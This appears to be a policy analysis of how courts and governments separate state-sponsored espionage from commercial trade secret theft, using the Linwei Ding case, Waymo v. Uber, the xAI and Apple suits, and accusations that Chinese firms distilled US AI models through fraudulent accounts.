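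Section 1831 charges fail more often than charges under similar laws because intent to benefit Beijing is difficult to prove, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026). The cases here fit that pattern. Chung, Liew and Xu were convicted at trial, but Zheng was convicted only of conspiracy, Fujian Jinhua was acquitted, the Pangang case collapsed and the officers never appeared in court. In August 2026 a judge threw out a former Google engineer's seven espionage convictions, and Congress is considering changes to the law, according to *Congress takes aim at familiar foil in US economic espionage prosecutions* (Ritti, 2026).

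### What Chinese spies have looked for

Prosecutions cover only thieves whom the authorities identified and chose to charge. The CSIS survey is broader, listing 224 publicly reported instances of Chinese espionage against the United States since 2000, whether or not they led to a trial. Where the researchers could identify the actor and the intent, the actor sought commercial technology in 54 percent of incidents, military technology in 29 percent, and information about civilian agencies or politicians in 17 percent.

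These shares add up to 100 percent, so the researchers seem to have put each incident in a single category, though they acknowledge that spies often obtained information of both commercial and military value. The balance also depends on what they excluded, which was attempts to smuggle controlled goods, usually weapons or restricted technology, but also more than 1,200 lawsuits over intellectual property.

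The 54 percent figure cannot be used to count violations of the norm, because it covers what technology spies wanted but not why they wanted it. Also, the actors in 41 percent of all incidents were private Chinese citizens rather than soldiers or officials. An AI model would be hard to classify in the survey, since it would fit both "commercial technology" and "military technology."

The survey does show a sharp drop in reported incidents after the 2015 agreement, followed by a recovery within a year. Tromblay notes that the security company FireEye had also seen network break-ins by Chinese-backed groups fall from 60 in early 2013 to fewer than 10 by mid-2016. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations cautioned at the time that the hackers might have become harder to detect.

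Another possible cause, largely unrelated to the norm, is Xi's campaign against corruption. CSIS reports that after he took power, he cracked down, as part of it, on military units that appeared to be stealing commercial technology and passing it to private companies for cash or favors. Those hackers worked for the state and supplied companies, but the officers may have been acting to enrich themselves. Whether such theft breaks the norm depends on whether a government "conducts" hacking that its soldiers do for their own profit.

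## The Linwei Ding case and the proof of benefit to a foreign government

The American prosecution closest to the theft of a frontier model is that of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whose espionage convictions a judge threw out in August 2026. Ding copied documents about the chips, networks and software that Google uses to train models such as Gemini, but not a model itself, while he was pursuing work with two Chinese companies. The court had to decide whether and when he also meant to benefit the Chinese government.

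### What Ding copied

Google hired Ding in 2019 to write software that helps its data centers run machine learning efficiently. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he began uploading confidential files to a personal cloud account on May 21, 2022 and continued at intervals until May 2, 2023. He pasted the contents into the notes app on his work laptop and converted the notes to PDF files before uploading them, which helped him avoid immediate detection. Prosecutors counted 1,255 documents totaling about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* reported that prosecutors treated 105 of the documents as trade secrets.

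Prosecutors sorted the secrets into seven categories. The categories covered Google's own AI chips, the machines it builds with those chips or with graphics processors it buys, the software that manages both kinds of machine, and a custom network card. Together, the secrets described how to join thousands of chips into a supercomputer for training large models.

In June 2022, less than a month after the uploads began, the head of Rongshu, a young Beijing company, offered Ding the job of chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan a month (about $14,800), plus a bonus and stock. Ding spent the following winter in China and met investors on Rongshu's behalf. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, which planned to sell software for managing large clusters of AI chips. MiraclePlus, a Beijing program that finances start-ups, took a 7 percent stake. In November 2023 Ding sent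 a document to a Zhisuan chat group, saying that the company only had to "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform and then adapt it to China.

Google did not know about either company. In early December 2023, it noticed that Ding had uploaded more files while he was in China. A colleague had been scanning Ding's badge at Google's California office to make him seem present. Ding told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Within weeks he had booked a one-way flight to Beijing and resigned. The FBI searched his home on January 6, 2024, the day before the flight.

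### Three theories of benefit

A grand jury indicted Ding in March 2024 on four counts of trade secret theft. The U.S. Department of Justice added economic espionage in February 2025, when a new indictment charged him with one count of theft and one of espionage for each of the seven categories of trade secrets. Both sets of charges concerned the same copying, but only the espionage counts required proof that Ding intended or knew it would benefit the Chinese state.

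Ding's lawyers asked Judge Vince Chhabria to dismiss the case, but he let the charges stand. At a hearing in April 2025, Chhabria said he could not "shake the feeling" that prosecutors would have left the matter alone if another country had been involved, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*.

*Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (Courthouse News, 2025) reports that the judge, much like the Second Circuit in *Zheng*, reasoned that no government need have sponsored the theft. He added that the thief does not have to hand over the secret either, because the crime is taking it with the necessary intent or knowledge.

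Chhabria was less impressed by the prosecutors' account of how Ding meant to benefit the state. They had three theories:

- Ding knew about China's AI policies. He had cited a 2017 government plan and newer rules on generative AI in a presentation for investors.
- He wanted to advance those policies by building computing capacity in China.
- He planned to sell services directly to state bodies. An internal Zhisuan memo named government agencies and universities as customers.

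The planned sales were enough for the case to proceed, since a court at that stage assumes the allegations are true. Chhabria doubted the two policy-based theories. He wrote that they could succeed only if Ding had the Chinese government in mind, not just China as a country or his own finances.

Chinese policy encourages the whole domestic AI industry, so almost any engineer who joins a Chinese AI company could say the work serves a national goal, especially when talking to investors. If saying so were enough, nearly every theft for a Chinese AI company would be espionage against the United States. Chhabria's reading requires a closer link between the thief's plans and the Chinese government.

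### The verdict and the problem of dates

The trial lasted 11 days in January 2026. Prosecutors relied on the investor presentation, the memo about state customers, and Ding's application to a talent program in Shanghai, in which he promised to help China match the world's best computing infrastructure. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) adds that the city government sponsored the program. Ding's lawyer, Grant Fondo, replied that his client had never used, transferred or tried to sell the files, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*. He also argued that they were not trade secrets.

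On January 29 the jury convicted Ding on all fourteen counts. The US attorney, Craig Missakian, said foreign interests were seeking "an unfair competitive advantage" while endangering national security.

Chhabria then spent months considering Ding's requests for acquittal or a new trial. He rejected a claim that prosecutors had improperly kept people of Chinese descent off the jury, Law360 reported. The espionage counts troubled him more. Prosecutors had charged copying between June 2022 and April 17, 2023, but their evidence about the Chinese government dated from the following autumn and winter.

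| Period | What Ding did with Google's files | What he was planning |
|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | Began uploading | Soon to receive an offer from Rongshu |
| June 2022 to April 17, 2023 (the period in the charges) | Kept uploading at intervals | A senior post at Rongshu |
| Late April and May 2023 | Stopped on May 2 | Starting Zhisuan |
| September to November 2023 | No copying in the charges | Contacts with possible state partners; a presentation on China's AI policy |
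| December 2023 | Uploaded more files and downloaded the old ones to his own laptop | Zhisuan's memo on state customers; the Shanghai application |

Criminal law generally requires the act and the criminal intent to coincide. Suppose an engineer copies a design in April to start a company, then decides in October to offer it to a foreign government ministry. He committed trade secret theft in April, and his later decision does not change what he intended then. If he makes another copy in October for the ministry, prosecutors can charge that copying as espionage.

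Ding made new copies in December 2023, days after telling Google that he had none. By then he was thinking about state customers, so the December download would have been a much better basis for the espionage charges. But the period charged in every count ended in April. At the hearing in June 2026, Chhabria told the prosecutors that they had not argued to the jury that Ding committed trade secret theft in December either. Prosecutor Molly Priedeman answered that the uploads and the download were different means of committing one continuing crime, with the same secrets and the same goal. Chhabria asked how the crime could have continued when the theft was already complete in April.

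Boome, who had presented the case at trial, said that a reasonable jury could conclude that Ding had planned as early as May 2022 to work with Chinese state bodies, and had later carried out the plan. This was the prosecutors' best argument, and it did not depend on December. Juries often infer an intention from what happens later, because people seldom write one down on the day they form it.

The inference works well for a general intention to profit, but less well for an intention to sell to a particular buyer. If a man sells stolen jewelry in autumn, it is reasonable to think he meant to sell it when he took it in spring, but he may not have met the buyer until summer. Ding's first known opportunity was a job at Rongshu, and his own company came later. Nothing about copying chip designs in 2022 suggested government customers rather than private ones. Chhabria called the inference a "real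 stretch".

### The acquittal

On June 29 Chhabria upheld Ding's theft convictions and refused a new trial, but left the question of benefit to the Chinese government for later, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). On August 20 he acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts, holding that no rational jury could have found beyond a reasonable doubt that Ding intended or knew of the required benefit.

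According to the order quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), none of the trial evidence indicated that Ding's colleagues in China had government ties, or that he meant to give the secrets to anyone in the government. At most, by late 2023, he intended to "make money off the Chinese government".

This is consistent with what Chhabria had held a year earlier. A government's involvement is not an element of the crime, but it is often the easiest way to prove the thief's intent. If an official commissions a theft, the thief knows whom it will help. Without an official, prosecutors must use the thief's plans to prove that knowledge, and when Ding did the charged copying, his plans were for a private job and perhaps a private company.

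The theft's poor organization also helped Ding. Law360 reported that Chhabria described it as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", which makes a long-standing scheme to supply the state harder to believe. *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* (Adams and Brown, 2026) also identifies timing and the defendant's ineptitude as weaknesses in the proof.

The remark about making money is more debatable than the point about dates. A company that sells a government something useful benefits the government as well as itself, and in 2025 Chhabria had accepted that planned services to state bodies could satisfy the statute. The Second Circuit had also held that a thief can intend both benefits. If Ding had copied the files while preparing a sale to a ministry, his wish to profit should not have been a defense.

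On the facts as Chhabria saw them, the theft also falls outside the 2015 norm, though he was not applying that norm. There was no sign that a government conducted the theft or knowingly supported it. The Shanghai program might count as state support, but Ding applied to it after the charged copying, and his application does not show that officials knew where his expertise came from.

The ruling is a trial judge's assessment of one defendant's state of mind, and it does not bind other courts. Chhabria did not decide that Google's secrets lacked military value or that China could gain nothing from them. The evidence of intent would be much stronger against a recruit who stole the same documents on an intelligence service's orders. Stealing a finished model would be no safer for the thief than stealing chip designs. But a thief can copy a model's weights in a single operation, so prosecutors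 would have to prove what the thief intended at that moment, and evidence that a state became interested a few months later might come too late.

### The sentence and the appeals

On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, according to *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026). Ding must also pay Google nearly $190,000 in restitution. Miller reports a fine of $2,500, while Business Today (2026) reports $25,000.

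The outcome would probably have been harsher in a country that punishes the theft of listed technologies. Under Taiwan's law, for example, prosecutors would have needed to prove only that the secrets belonged to a listed technology and that Ding meant them for use abroad. His plans for Rongshu and Zhisuan are much better evidence that he meant the secrets for use abroad than that he intended to benefit a foreign government.

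The Justice Department has appealed to restore the espionage convictions, according to the Associated Press report *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (ABC News, 2026), and Ding has appealed his conviction for theft. The appeals go to the Ninth Circuit, which covers California. Its judges will decide whether a rational jury could have convicted on this evidence, without deferring to Chhabria. Because Chhabria acquitted Ding after the jury had found him guilty, they could restore the verdict without another trial. They could also settle, for the western states, whether section 1831 requires state sponsorship. The guidance for trial judges there still suggests that it does.

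### Sanctions after the acquittal

On October 19, 2026, two months after the acquittal, the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three investment entities that MiraclePlus owns or controls. The department called trade secret theft a threat to American "economic, foreign policy, and national security interests", according to IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026). The sanctions bar Americans from investing in significant amounts of the five entities' shares or debt.

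Congress passed the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act in 2022, and it became law on January 5, 2023. The government first used it to impose sanctions in February 2026. *What Every Multinational Should Know About … The First Use of Economic Sanctions*, from the law firm Foley & Lardner, describes this as a move away from treating trade secret theft solely as a commercial dispute. *Imposition of sanctions with respect to theft of trade secrets*, the section of the U.S. Code that now contains the Act, covers significant thefts from Americans that threaten national security, foreign policy, or the country's economic health or financial stability. An economic threat is therefore enough, and the Act does not require a benefit to a foreign government.

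The State Department could therefore act without contradicting the court. The department found that Zhisuan had knowingly engaged in or benefited from the theft, and that MiraclePlus had supported it financially or otherwise. A company can benefit from files that its founder copied before it existed, so the date of Ding's plans mattered much less than it had at trial. The department also did not have to prove its case to a jury beyond a reasonable doubt.

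The theft therefore counts as an ordinary commercial crime in the criminal case, at least until the appeal, while the State Department describes it as a threat to national security. Neither description establishes what a foreign government wanted. The sanctions do show that the executive branch can still respond to a theft as a security matter after an acquittal for espionage.

The next day, China's commerce ministry called the sanctions "egregious", said China's progress in AI had nothing to do with stealing trade secrets, and promised unspecified countermeasures.

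### A bill to remove the question

In July 2026, about a month before the acquittal, Senators John Cornyn and Tom Cotton and Representative John Moolenaar introduced the Stop PRC Economic Espionage Act to make such cases easier to prove. The Senate version was still in committee at the end of August, according to BillTrack50's *Stop PRC Economic Espionage Act of 2026* (2026).

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Stop PRC Economic Espionage Act of 2026* (2026) would change only the definition of a "foreign instrumentality". An organization now qualifies only if a foreign government substantially owns, controls or sponsors it. The bill would keep that test but also count any organization "domiciled in a covered nation", meaning China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.

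Under the proposed Stop PRC Economic Espionage Act, prosecutors would not have to prove ties to the Chinese government. The bill's sponsors argue that no Chinese company is truly private, because Chinese law makes every business answer to the Communist Party. In the Office of Senator John Cornyn's *Cornyn, Cotton, Moolenaar Introduce Stop PRC Economic Espionage Act* (2026), Cornyn said the change would let the government prosecute "without the burden of proving the obvious". But the judge in the Ding case saw no government ties among Ding's colleagues.

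Under the new definition, a future defendant in Ding's position would be much easier to convict. Prosecutors would have to show that he intended or knew that the theft would benefit Rongshu, a Beijing company that was courting him during almost the whole period covered by the charges. They would still have to connect that benefit to the copying, and a defendant could still say he took the files only for himself. The Constitution bars Congress from applying the new definition to what Ding has already done.

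For Chinese recipients, the bill would remove most of the difference between economic espionage and ordinary trade secret theft. Stealing a recipe on behalf of a private noodle company in Chengdu would be economic espionage, just like stealing a frontier model for the Chinese army. Taiwan and South Korea made theft a security crime based on lists of technologies, whereas the bill would do so based on the recipient's home country. A conviction would be even weaker evidence that a foreign state had broken the norm, because prosecutors would not have to show that a state controlled the recipient, let alone that it knew about the theft.

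The bill does not define "domiciled", which could produce odd results. An American carmaker's subsidiary in Shanghai would apparently count as a foreign instrumentality of China. An AI company whose Chinese founders had moved it to Singapore might not, unless prosecutors proved government control under the existing definition.

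## Trade secret disputes between technology companies

Ding's case was hard to classify because prosecutors thought his plans involved the Chinese state and the judge did not. When an engineer takes files from one American company to another, state involvement is usually not in question. Some of the best-known disputes of this kind concern driverless cars and AI, which armies also want, so they help show what makes the theft of dual-use technology plainly commercial.

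### Waymo, Uber and Anthony Levandowski

Anthony Levandowski was a founding member of Google's driverless car project, which later became Waymo. He led its work on lidar, sensors that measure distance with laser light. In the months before he resigned in January 2016, he downloaded circuit board schematics, instructions for installing and testing the sensors, and an internal tracking document, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Uber Self-Driving Car Executive Indicted For Alleged Theft Of Trade Secrets* (2019). Prosecutors put the total at about 14,000 files (Stone, 2019, *Ex-Google engineer charged with stealing company's trade secrets for driverless cars*). Levandowski was already involved with two competing firms, and within months Uber agreed to buy one of them and hire him.

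Waymo sued Uber in February 2017 and originally wanted $1.86 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Uber and Waymo trade theft battle ends in surprise $245M settlement* (2018). The companies settled in February 2018, four days into the trial. Uber gave Waymo shares worth about $245 million, or 0.34 percent of the company, and promised to keep Waymo's confidential information out of its hardware and software. Fortune (2018) noted that this promise went further than the lawsuit, which had concerned only hardware. Axios' *Stunner* (2018) suggested that the sum was small because Waymo's lawyers had not shown economic harm, or because Waymo's parent, Alphabet, still considered Uber valuable. Alphabet already owned part of Uber, so the settlement gave it a larger interest in the success of the company it had accused. The Pentagon would probably not settle the theft of a missile design on similar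 terms.

PBS (2019) reported that the judge in the lawsuit had recommended a criminal investigation. In August 2019 a grand jury indicted Levandowski on 33 counts, all under section 1832, and a corporate fraud unit handled the prosecution. He pleaded guilty to one count, for taking the tracking document. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*, he admitted that he had meant to use it to benefit himself and Uber.

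Judge William Alsup called the theft "the biggest trade secret crime I have ever seen". In August 2020 he sentenced Levandowski to 18 months in prison, a $95,000 fine and about $756,000 in restitution. The pandemic delayed the prison term, and Levandowski had not begun it when President Trump pardoned him on January 20, 2021, according to DisputeSoft. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary Regarding Executive Grants of Clemency* (2021) described his offense as "a single criminal count arising from civil litigation" and quoted Alsup calling him an engineer "that our country needs".

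### Car engineers who left for Chinese companies

Xiaolang Zhang designed and tested circuit boards for Apple's driverless car project. Authorities arrested him at San Jose airport in 2018 as he was about to fly to China to work for the electric carmaker XPeng, according to Fortune (2022). Prosecutors accused him of downloading a 25-page document with circuit board drawings to his wife's computer. He pleaded guilty to one count of trade secret theft, and a judge sentenced him to 120 days in prison in February 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Apple Engineer Sentenced to 4 Months for Trade Secrets Theft* (2024). His sentence was much shorter than Levandowski's. The thefts differed in scale, but a planned move to a Chinese company evidently did not guarantee a severe sentence. Prosecutors charged another Apple engineer, Jizhong Chen, in 2019.

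The case of Weibao Wang, a third Apple engineer, shows that thefts described very differently can lead to the same charge. Wang allegedly took the entire source code of Apple's driverless system, among other secrets. He had accepted a job with the American subsidiary of a Chinese company more than four months before he told Apple he was leaving. When agents searched his home in June 2018, he told them he had no plans to travel, but he flew to Guangzhou that night.

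The U.S. Department of Justice announced Wang's indictment in May 2023 in two press releases. In *Former Apple Employee Charged With Theft Of Trade Secrets*, the US attorney in San Francisco spoke of people who "cheat the system" and profit from others' work. *Justice Department Announces Five Cases* presented the same indictment as the work of a strike force against "hostile nation-states", alongside cases about Russian intelligence and Iranian missiles. CNN (2023) then reported that the defendants in all five cases had allegedly stolen or diverted technology for the Russian, Chinese and Iranian governments. But all six counts against Wang were under section 1832, the ordinary trade secret offense.

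In another of the five cases, prosecutors also charged a software engineer in Southern California with ordinary trade secret theft, despite stronger signs of a government link. He allegedly kept a folder labeled "ChinaGovernment" on his work laptop, with documents about supplying technology to Chinese companies and government bodies. The software he allegedly stole was under export control, partly because manufacturers can use it to make parts for nuclear submarines.

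In 2019 Tesla sued Guangzhi Cao, an engineer who had copied source code for Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, to a personal cloud account before he joined XPeng. Cao admitted the copying but denied giving XPeng anything, and Tesla did not sue XPeng. Tesla and Cao settled in 2021.

### xAI, OpenAI and Apple

The first major trade secret suits between frontier AI developers came from xAI, the company Elon Musk founded to compete with OpenAI. On August 28, 2025, it sued Xuechen Li, one of its first engineers, who was about to join OpenAI. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) alleged breach of his confidentiality agreement, trade secret misappropriation, illegal access to computer data under California law, and fraud. According to xAI, Li resigned three days after selling about $7 million of xAI shares, then admitted in writing, with a criminal lawyer present, that he had taken secrets and tried to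 hide it (Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025)). He allegedly took files that included the company's entire source code.

The Deep Dive's *xAI Seeks Emergency Order to Block Ex-Employee From Starting at OpenAI* reported that xAI wanted damages, access to Li's devices and cloud accounts, and a bar on his working for OpenAI or any other competitor until xAI had recovered its secrets. Within a week, a judge issued a temporary order against him. Li's lawyer worried that parts of the order could make him incriminate himself in a possible criminal case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025). OpenAI withdrew its job offer. There appears to be no public judgment yet on whether Li is liable.

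Li is a Chinese national, but his nationality did not matter to xAI's claims. The company accused him of being a disloyal employee who took its code to an American competitor, and the code's destination was relevant to the claims.

In September 2025 xAI also sued OpenAI. Eight employees had left for OpenAI in quick succession, and two of them, Li and Jimmy Fraiture, had allegedly copied source code and other confidential material. OpenAI (2025) called the suit the latest in a series of meritless lawsuits by Musk. Judge Rita Lin dismissed it in February 2026 but allowed xAI to try again. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, by a lawyer who represents companies in such disputes, explains that xAI had described what the employees did before they joined OpenAI but had not alleged that OpenAI received the secrets, used them or made a job conditional on them.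 The early order against Li also weakened the case, because Li never started at OpenAI and so could hardly have used xAI's code there.

On June 15, 2026, Lin dismissed the amended suit for good, calling further attempts "futile" (South China Morning Post, *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). She held that asking a new hire to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*, 2026).

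A government accused of breaking the norm could similarly argue that an engineer stole and a company it finances hired him, but that neither fact shows that officials took part in the theft or knew about it. Other governments can accept weaker evidence than Lin required, but they still have to connect the theft to the state.

Proving that a company used stolen AI secrets can be just as hard. In a 2019 dispute over driverless cars, a court inferred that the start-up AllRide had used code from its competitor WeRide. AllRide had demonstrated advanced driving only ten weeks after WeRide's hardware chief left, and an expert testified that no one could have developed it independently in that time. AllRide had also mounted its radar in the same unusual place on the roof as WeRide, whose code required that position. Beck Reed Riden doubts that such clues will be as useful against AI developers, which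 release new abilities so often that a sudden improvement is weak evidence of copying.

Apple became OpenAI's second accuser on July 10, 2026, when it sued the company, its hardware start-up io Products and two former Apple employees, alleging a coordinated scheme to speed up OpenAI's move into consumer devices (Law360's *Apple Alleges OpenAI, Ex-Employees Took Trade Secrets*). One employee allegedly kept a company laptop and used a login flaw to download dozens of confidential hardware files, according to The Irish Times' *Apple sues OpenAI and two former employees for alleged theft* (2026). In August Apple said that at least 11 more former employees had kept or used its information, which it called "misappropriation at the organizational level" (Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*). The dispute is about devices rather than AI models, and no court appears to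 have ruled on the claims.

More trade secret suits are likely. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* say the suits are popular because companies compete fiercely for engineers and lack other legal protection for AI technology.

### What makes these cases commercial

| Case | Destination | State involvement | Technology | Remedy at stake | Who brought it |
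|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo v. Uber | American company | None alleged | Lidar | Money and limits on use | Waymo |
| Levandowski | The same company | None alleged | Lidar and project plans | Prison, fine and restitution | Prosecutors |
| Zhang | Chinese carmaker | None charged | Circuit boards for driverless cars | Prison and fine | Prosecutors |
| Wang | American subsidiary of a Chinese company | None charged, despite the strike force's announcement | Driverless car software | Prison and fine | Prosecutors |
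| Tesla and Cao | Chinese carmaker | None alleged | Driver-assistance software | Damages and court orders | Tesla |
| xAI v. Li | American AI developer | None alleged | Source code for an AI model | Damages, return of files and a delay in changing jobs | xAI |
| xAI v. OpenAI | American AI developer | None alleged | Source code for an AI model | Damages and court orders | xAI |
| Apple v. OpenAI | American AI developer | None alleged | Consumer hardware | Damages and court orders | Apple |

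These cases look commercial for reasons other than the technology, since lidar and driving software are as plainly dual-use as many AI systems. The American military's research agency held prize races for driverless vehicles in the 2000s because it wanted vehicles that could cross a battlefield.

Who brought the case also makes little difference. Waymo sued for money and prosecutors sought punishment over the same conduct. In the cases with Chinese destinations, officials talked about the cases differently but brought the same type of charge.

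The cases share a private motive and no proven state involvement. The engineers wanted better jobs or their own companies, and their new employers wanted products to sell. The evidence that no state was involved is weaker for the engineers bound for China, because prosecutors using section 1832 did not need to find out what Chinese officials knew.

### Changing one fact in Waymo v. Uber

If Levandowski had taken a frontier model's weights to Uber instead of lidar files, the theft would have been just as commercial, because he would still have wanted to benefit himself and his new employer, and Uber would still have wanted to overtake a competitor. Trade secret law would also apply, since weights "comfortably satisfy" its definition, according to Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*. Use might even be easier to prove than with source code, because if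 Uber ran the weights unchanged, an expert could compare them with the originals.

However, the settlement would have been much less satisfactory if Levandowski had taken model weights. Uber could keep Waymo's designs out of its cars, but anyone who found a forgotten copy of the weights would have a working model. Officials would have a good security reason to find every copy, but their concern about where the weights might go next would not change why Levandowski took them.

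If the buyer of the lidar files were a private carmaker in Guangzhou, the purpose would still be to sell cars, and prosecutors would probably bring the same charge, as they did against Zhang and Wang. The pending Stop PRC Economic Espionage Act would make this theft economic espionage, even though the motives of the engineer and the carmaker would not have changed.

State involvement would make a bigger difference. If a foreign industry ministry had paid Levandowski to copy the files to help its country's carmaker catch up, the theft would be commercial espionage, at least if an insider's download counts as "cyber-enabled". If a defense ministry had paid him to copy the same files because it wanted driverless supply trucks, the theft would be security espionage.

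### Whether private thefts can show anything about the norm

The norm binds only states, so none of these private thefts violated it. They still show that someone can take a technology with military uses without a security purpose. Levandowski took driverless-vehicle technology for profit, and the army's interest in it was not a motive.

A defender of the objection can reply that a government, unlike Uber, has an army, and that someone in a government that steals a model will probably think of a military use for it. So only cases in which a state is the thief can show how often states steal dual-use technology solely to help companies. The 2014 indictment of the five Chinese officers is the most relevant, because Westinghouse was among their alleged targets and nuclear technology has military uses. If the allegations are true, the officers stole dual-use technology to help a company.

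## Copying models through mass queries, and what counts as government support

American accusations that Chinese AI companies distilled American models raise the question of how much a government must do to "conduct or knowingly support" a private theft, in the words of the 2015 norm. The companies had business reasons to copy the models, and the accusing agencies allege little more against the Chinese government than that it probably knew about the copying.

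### The accusations

A company that trains its model on another model's answers can focus on a particular skill, such as programming, by choosing its questions. It can also have the stronger model grade the weaker one's work, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from CNAS, a Washington research organization. The Chinese companies allegedly did this through false accounts and resellers, because American developers restrict access from China.

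In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of holding 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts, Defense One (2026) reported. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of them, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*. The same month, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect its models' answers. Google described a campaign of over 100,000 prompts but did not name anyone responsible.

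Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimates that Anthropic's 16 million exchanges came to between 150 and 400 billion tokens, the fragments of words that language models process. CNAS compares this with the 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples that DeepSeek is thought to have used to refine its R1 model. Even a third of the total would be about 8 to 21 times as large, not larger "by orders of magnitude" as CNAS concludes, and DeepSeek's own share must have been well below a third. The quantities are still big enough to matter, but outsiders cannot tell how much they improved the Chinese models without training the same model twice, with and without the copied answers.

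The White House took up the accusation on April 23, 2026, in a memorandum called NSTM-4. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that foreign entities "principally based in China" were distilling American frontier models in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns. He named no companies. He promised to share information with developers, help them coordinate their defenses and explore ways of holding the copiers accountable. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, found these measures underwhelming. The next day, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, and sent a formal message to Beijing. In July, Kratsios accused Moonshot AI of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3 (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company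 of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*).

The most detailed accusation came on September 8, when the National Security Agency, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The advisory names six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies wrote that these companies had extracted "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests" since at least late 2024, and that distillation was the core of their development strategy. The advisory lists which American models each company used and, in most cases, what it used them for.

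Some of the advisory's dates cannot be right. The agencies say DeepSeek copied GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in early 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic released those two models only in the second half of that year. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions. The error does not refute the accusation, but it is a reason not to take the advisory's less detailed claims on trust.

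### What Beijing is supposed to have known

In one of those less detailed claims, the agencies wrote that the six companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", and later that the Chinese AI sector had turned to distillation "likely with the knowledge of the Chinese government". In American intelligence reports, "likely" usually means a probability of about 55 to 80 percent.

The agencies offer this as a judgment. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that they inferred awareness rather than documented it, and that they present no direct evidence of state direction or coordination. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* describes the practice as "tacitly encouraged but not directed" by leaders in Beijing. That is a stronger claim than awareness, and the agencies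 do not make it in the passages where they attribute the campaigns.

The inference probably rests on the fact that the campaigns were large and went on for well over a year, in an industry that Chinese officials watch closely. CNAS adds that the three campaigns Anthropic described followed a similar pattern although different companies ran them, and takes this as a sign of "possibly coordinated" efforts. But the companies may have bought access from the same resellers, who also serve many ordinary customers. A House committee found that some resellers' traffic runs over the networks of China Telecom and China Unicom, which are state-owned, but this is almost no evidence that officials knew about the campaigns.

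Chinese officials certainly knew of the accusation after Anthropic's disclosure in February 2026 and the State Department's message in April, and they could have asked the companies whether it was true. The agencies are therefore very likely right about awareness in the months since then. Their claim is a substantial one for 2024 and 2025, and they have published nothing that would let anyone check it.

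### From ignorance to direction

A government can be involved in private copying to very different degrees. The table rests on the provisional assumptions that distillation is theft and that the copiers seek a competitive advantage. Its last column gives the result of the test international lawyers use to decide when private conduct counts as a state's own act.

| Degree of involvement | What the government does | Breach of the 2015 norm? | The state's own act in international law? |
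|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Does not know about the copying | No | No |
| Awareness | Knows, but has no part in it | No | No |
| Tolerance | Knows, could stop it and chooses not to | Doubtful | No, though it may breach a separate duty |
| Encouragement | Rewards the copying or helps with it | Yes, if it knows what it is helping | Usually not |
| Direction | Orders the copying or controls how the company does it | Yes | Yes |

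The agencies' accusation amounts to a claim that the government knew about the copying. The norm covers only support that a government gives knowingly, so a government that knows about the copying but doesn't support it has kept its promise.

Someone could argue that the Chinese government tolerates the copying, since it polices its internet more tightly than almost any other government and resellers of American models advertise openly on Chinese shopping sites. If officials knew about these shops, they could presumably have closed many of them. But Obama accepted in 2015 that Xi could not vouch for everyone on Chinese soil, so it is hard to read the norm as a promise to stop every private thief. Tolerance looks more like support when officials protect the copier, for instance by ordering the police to drop a case.

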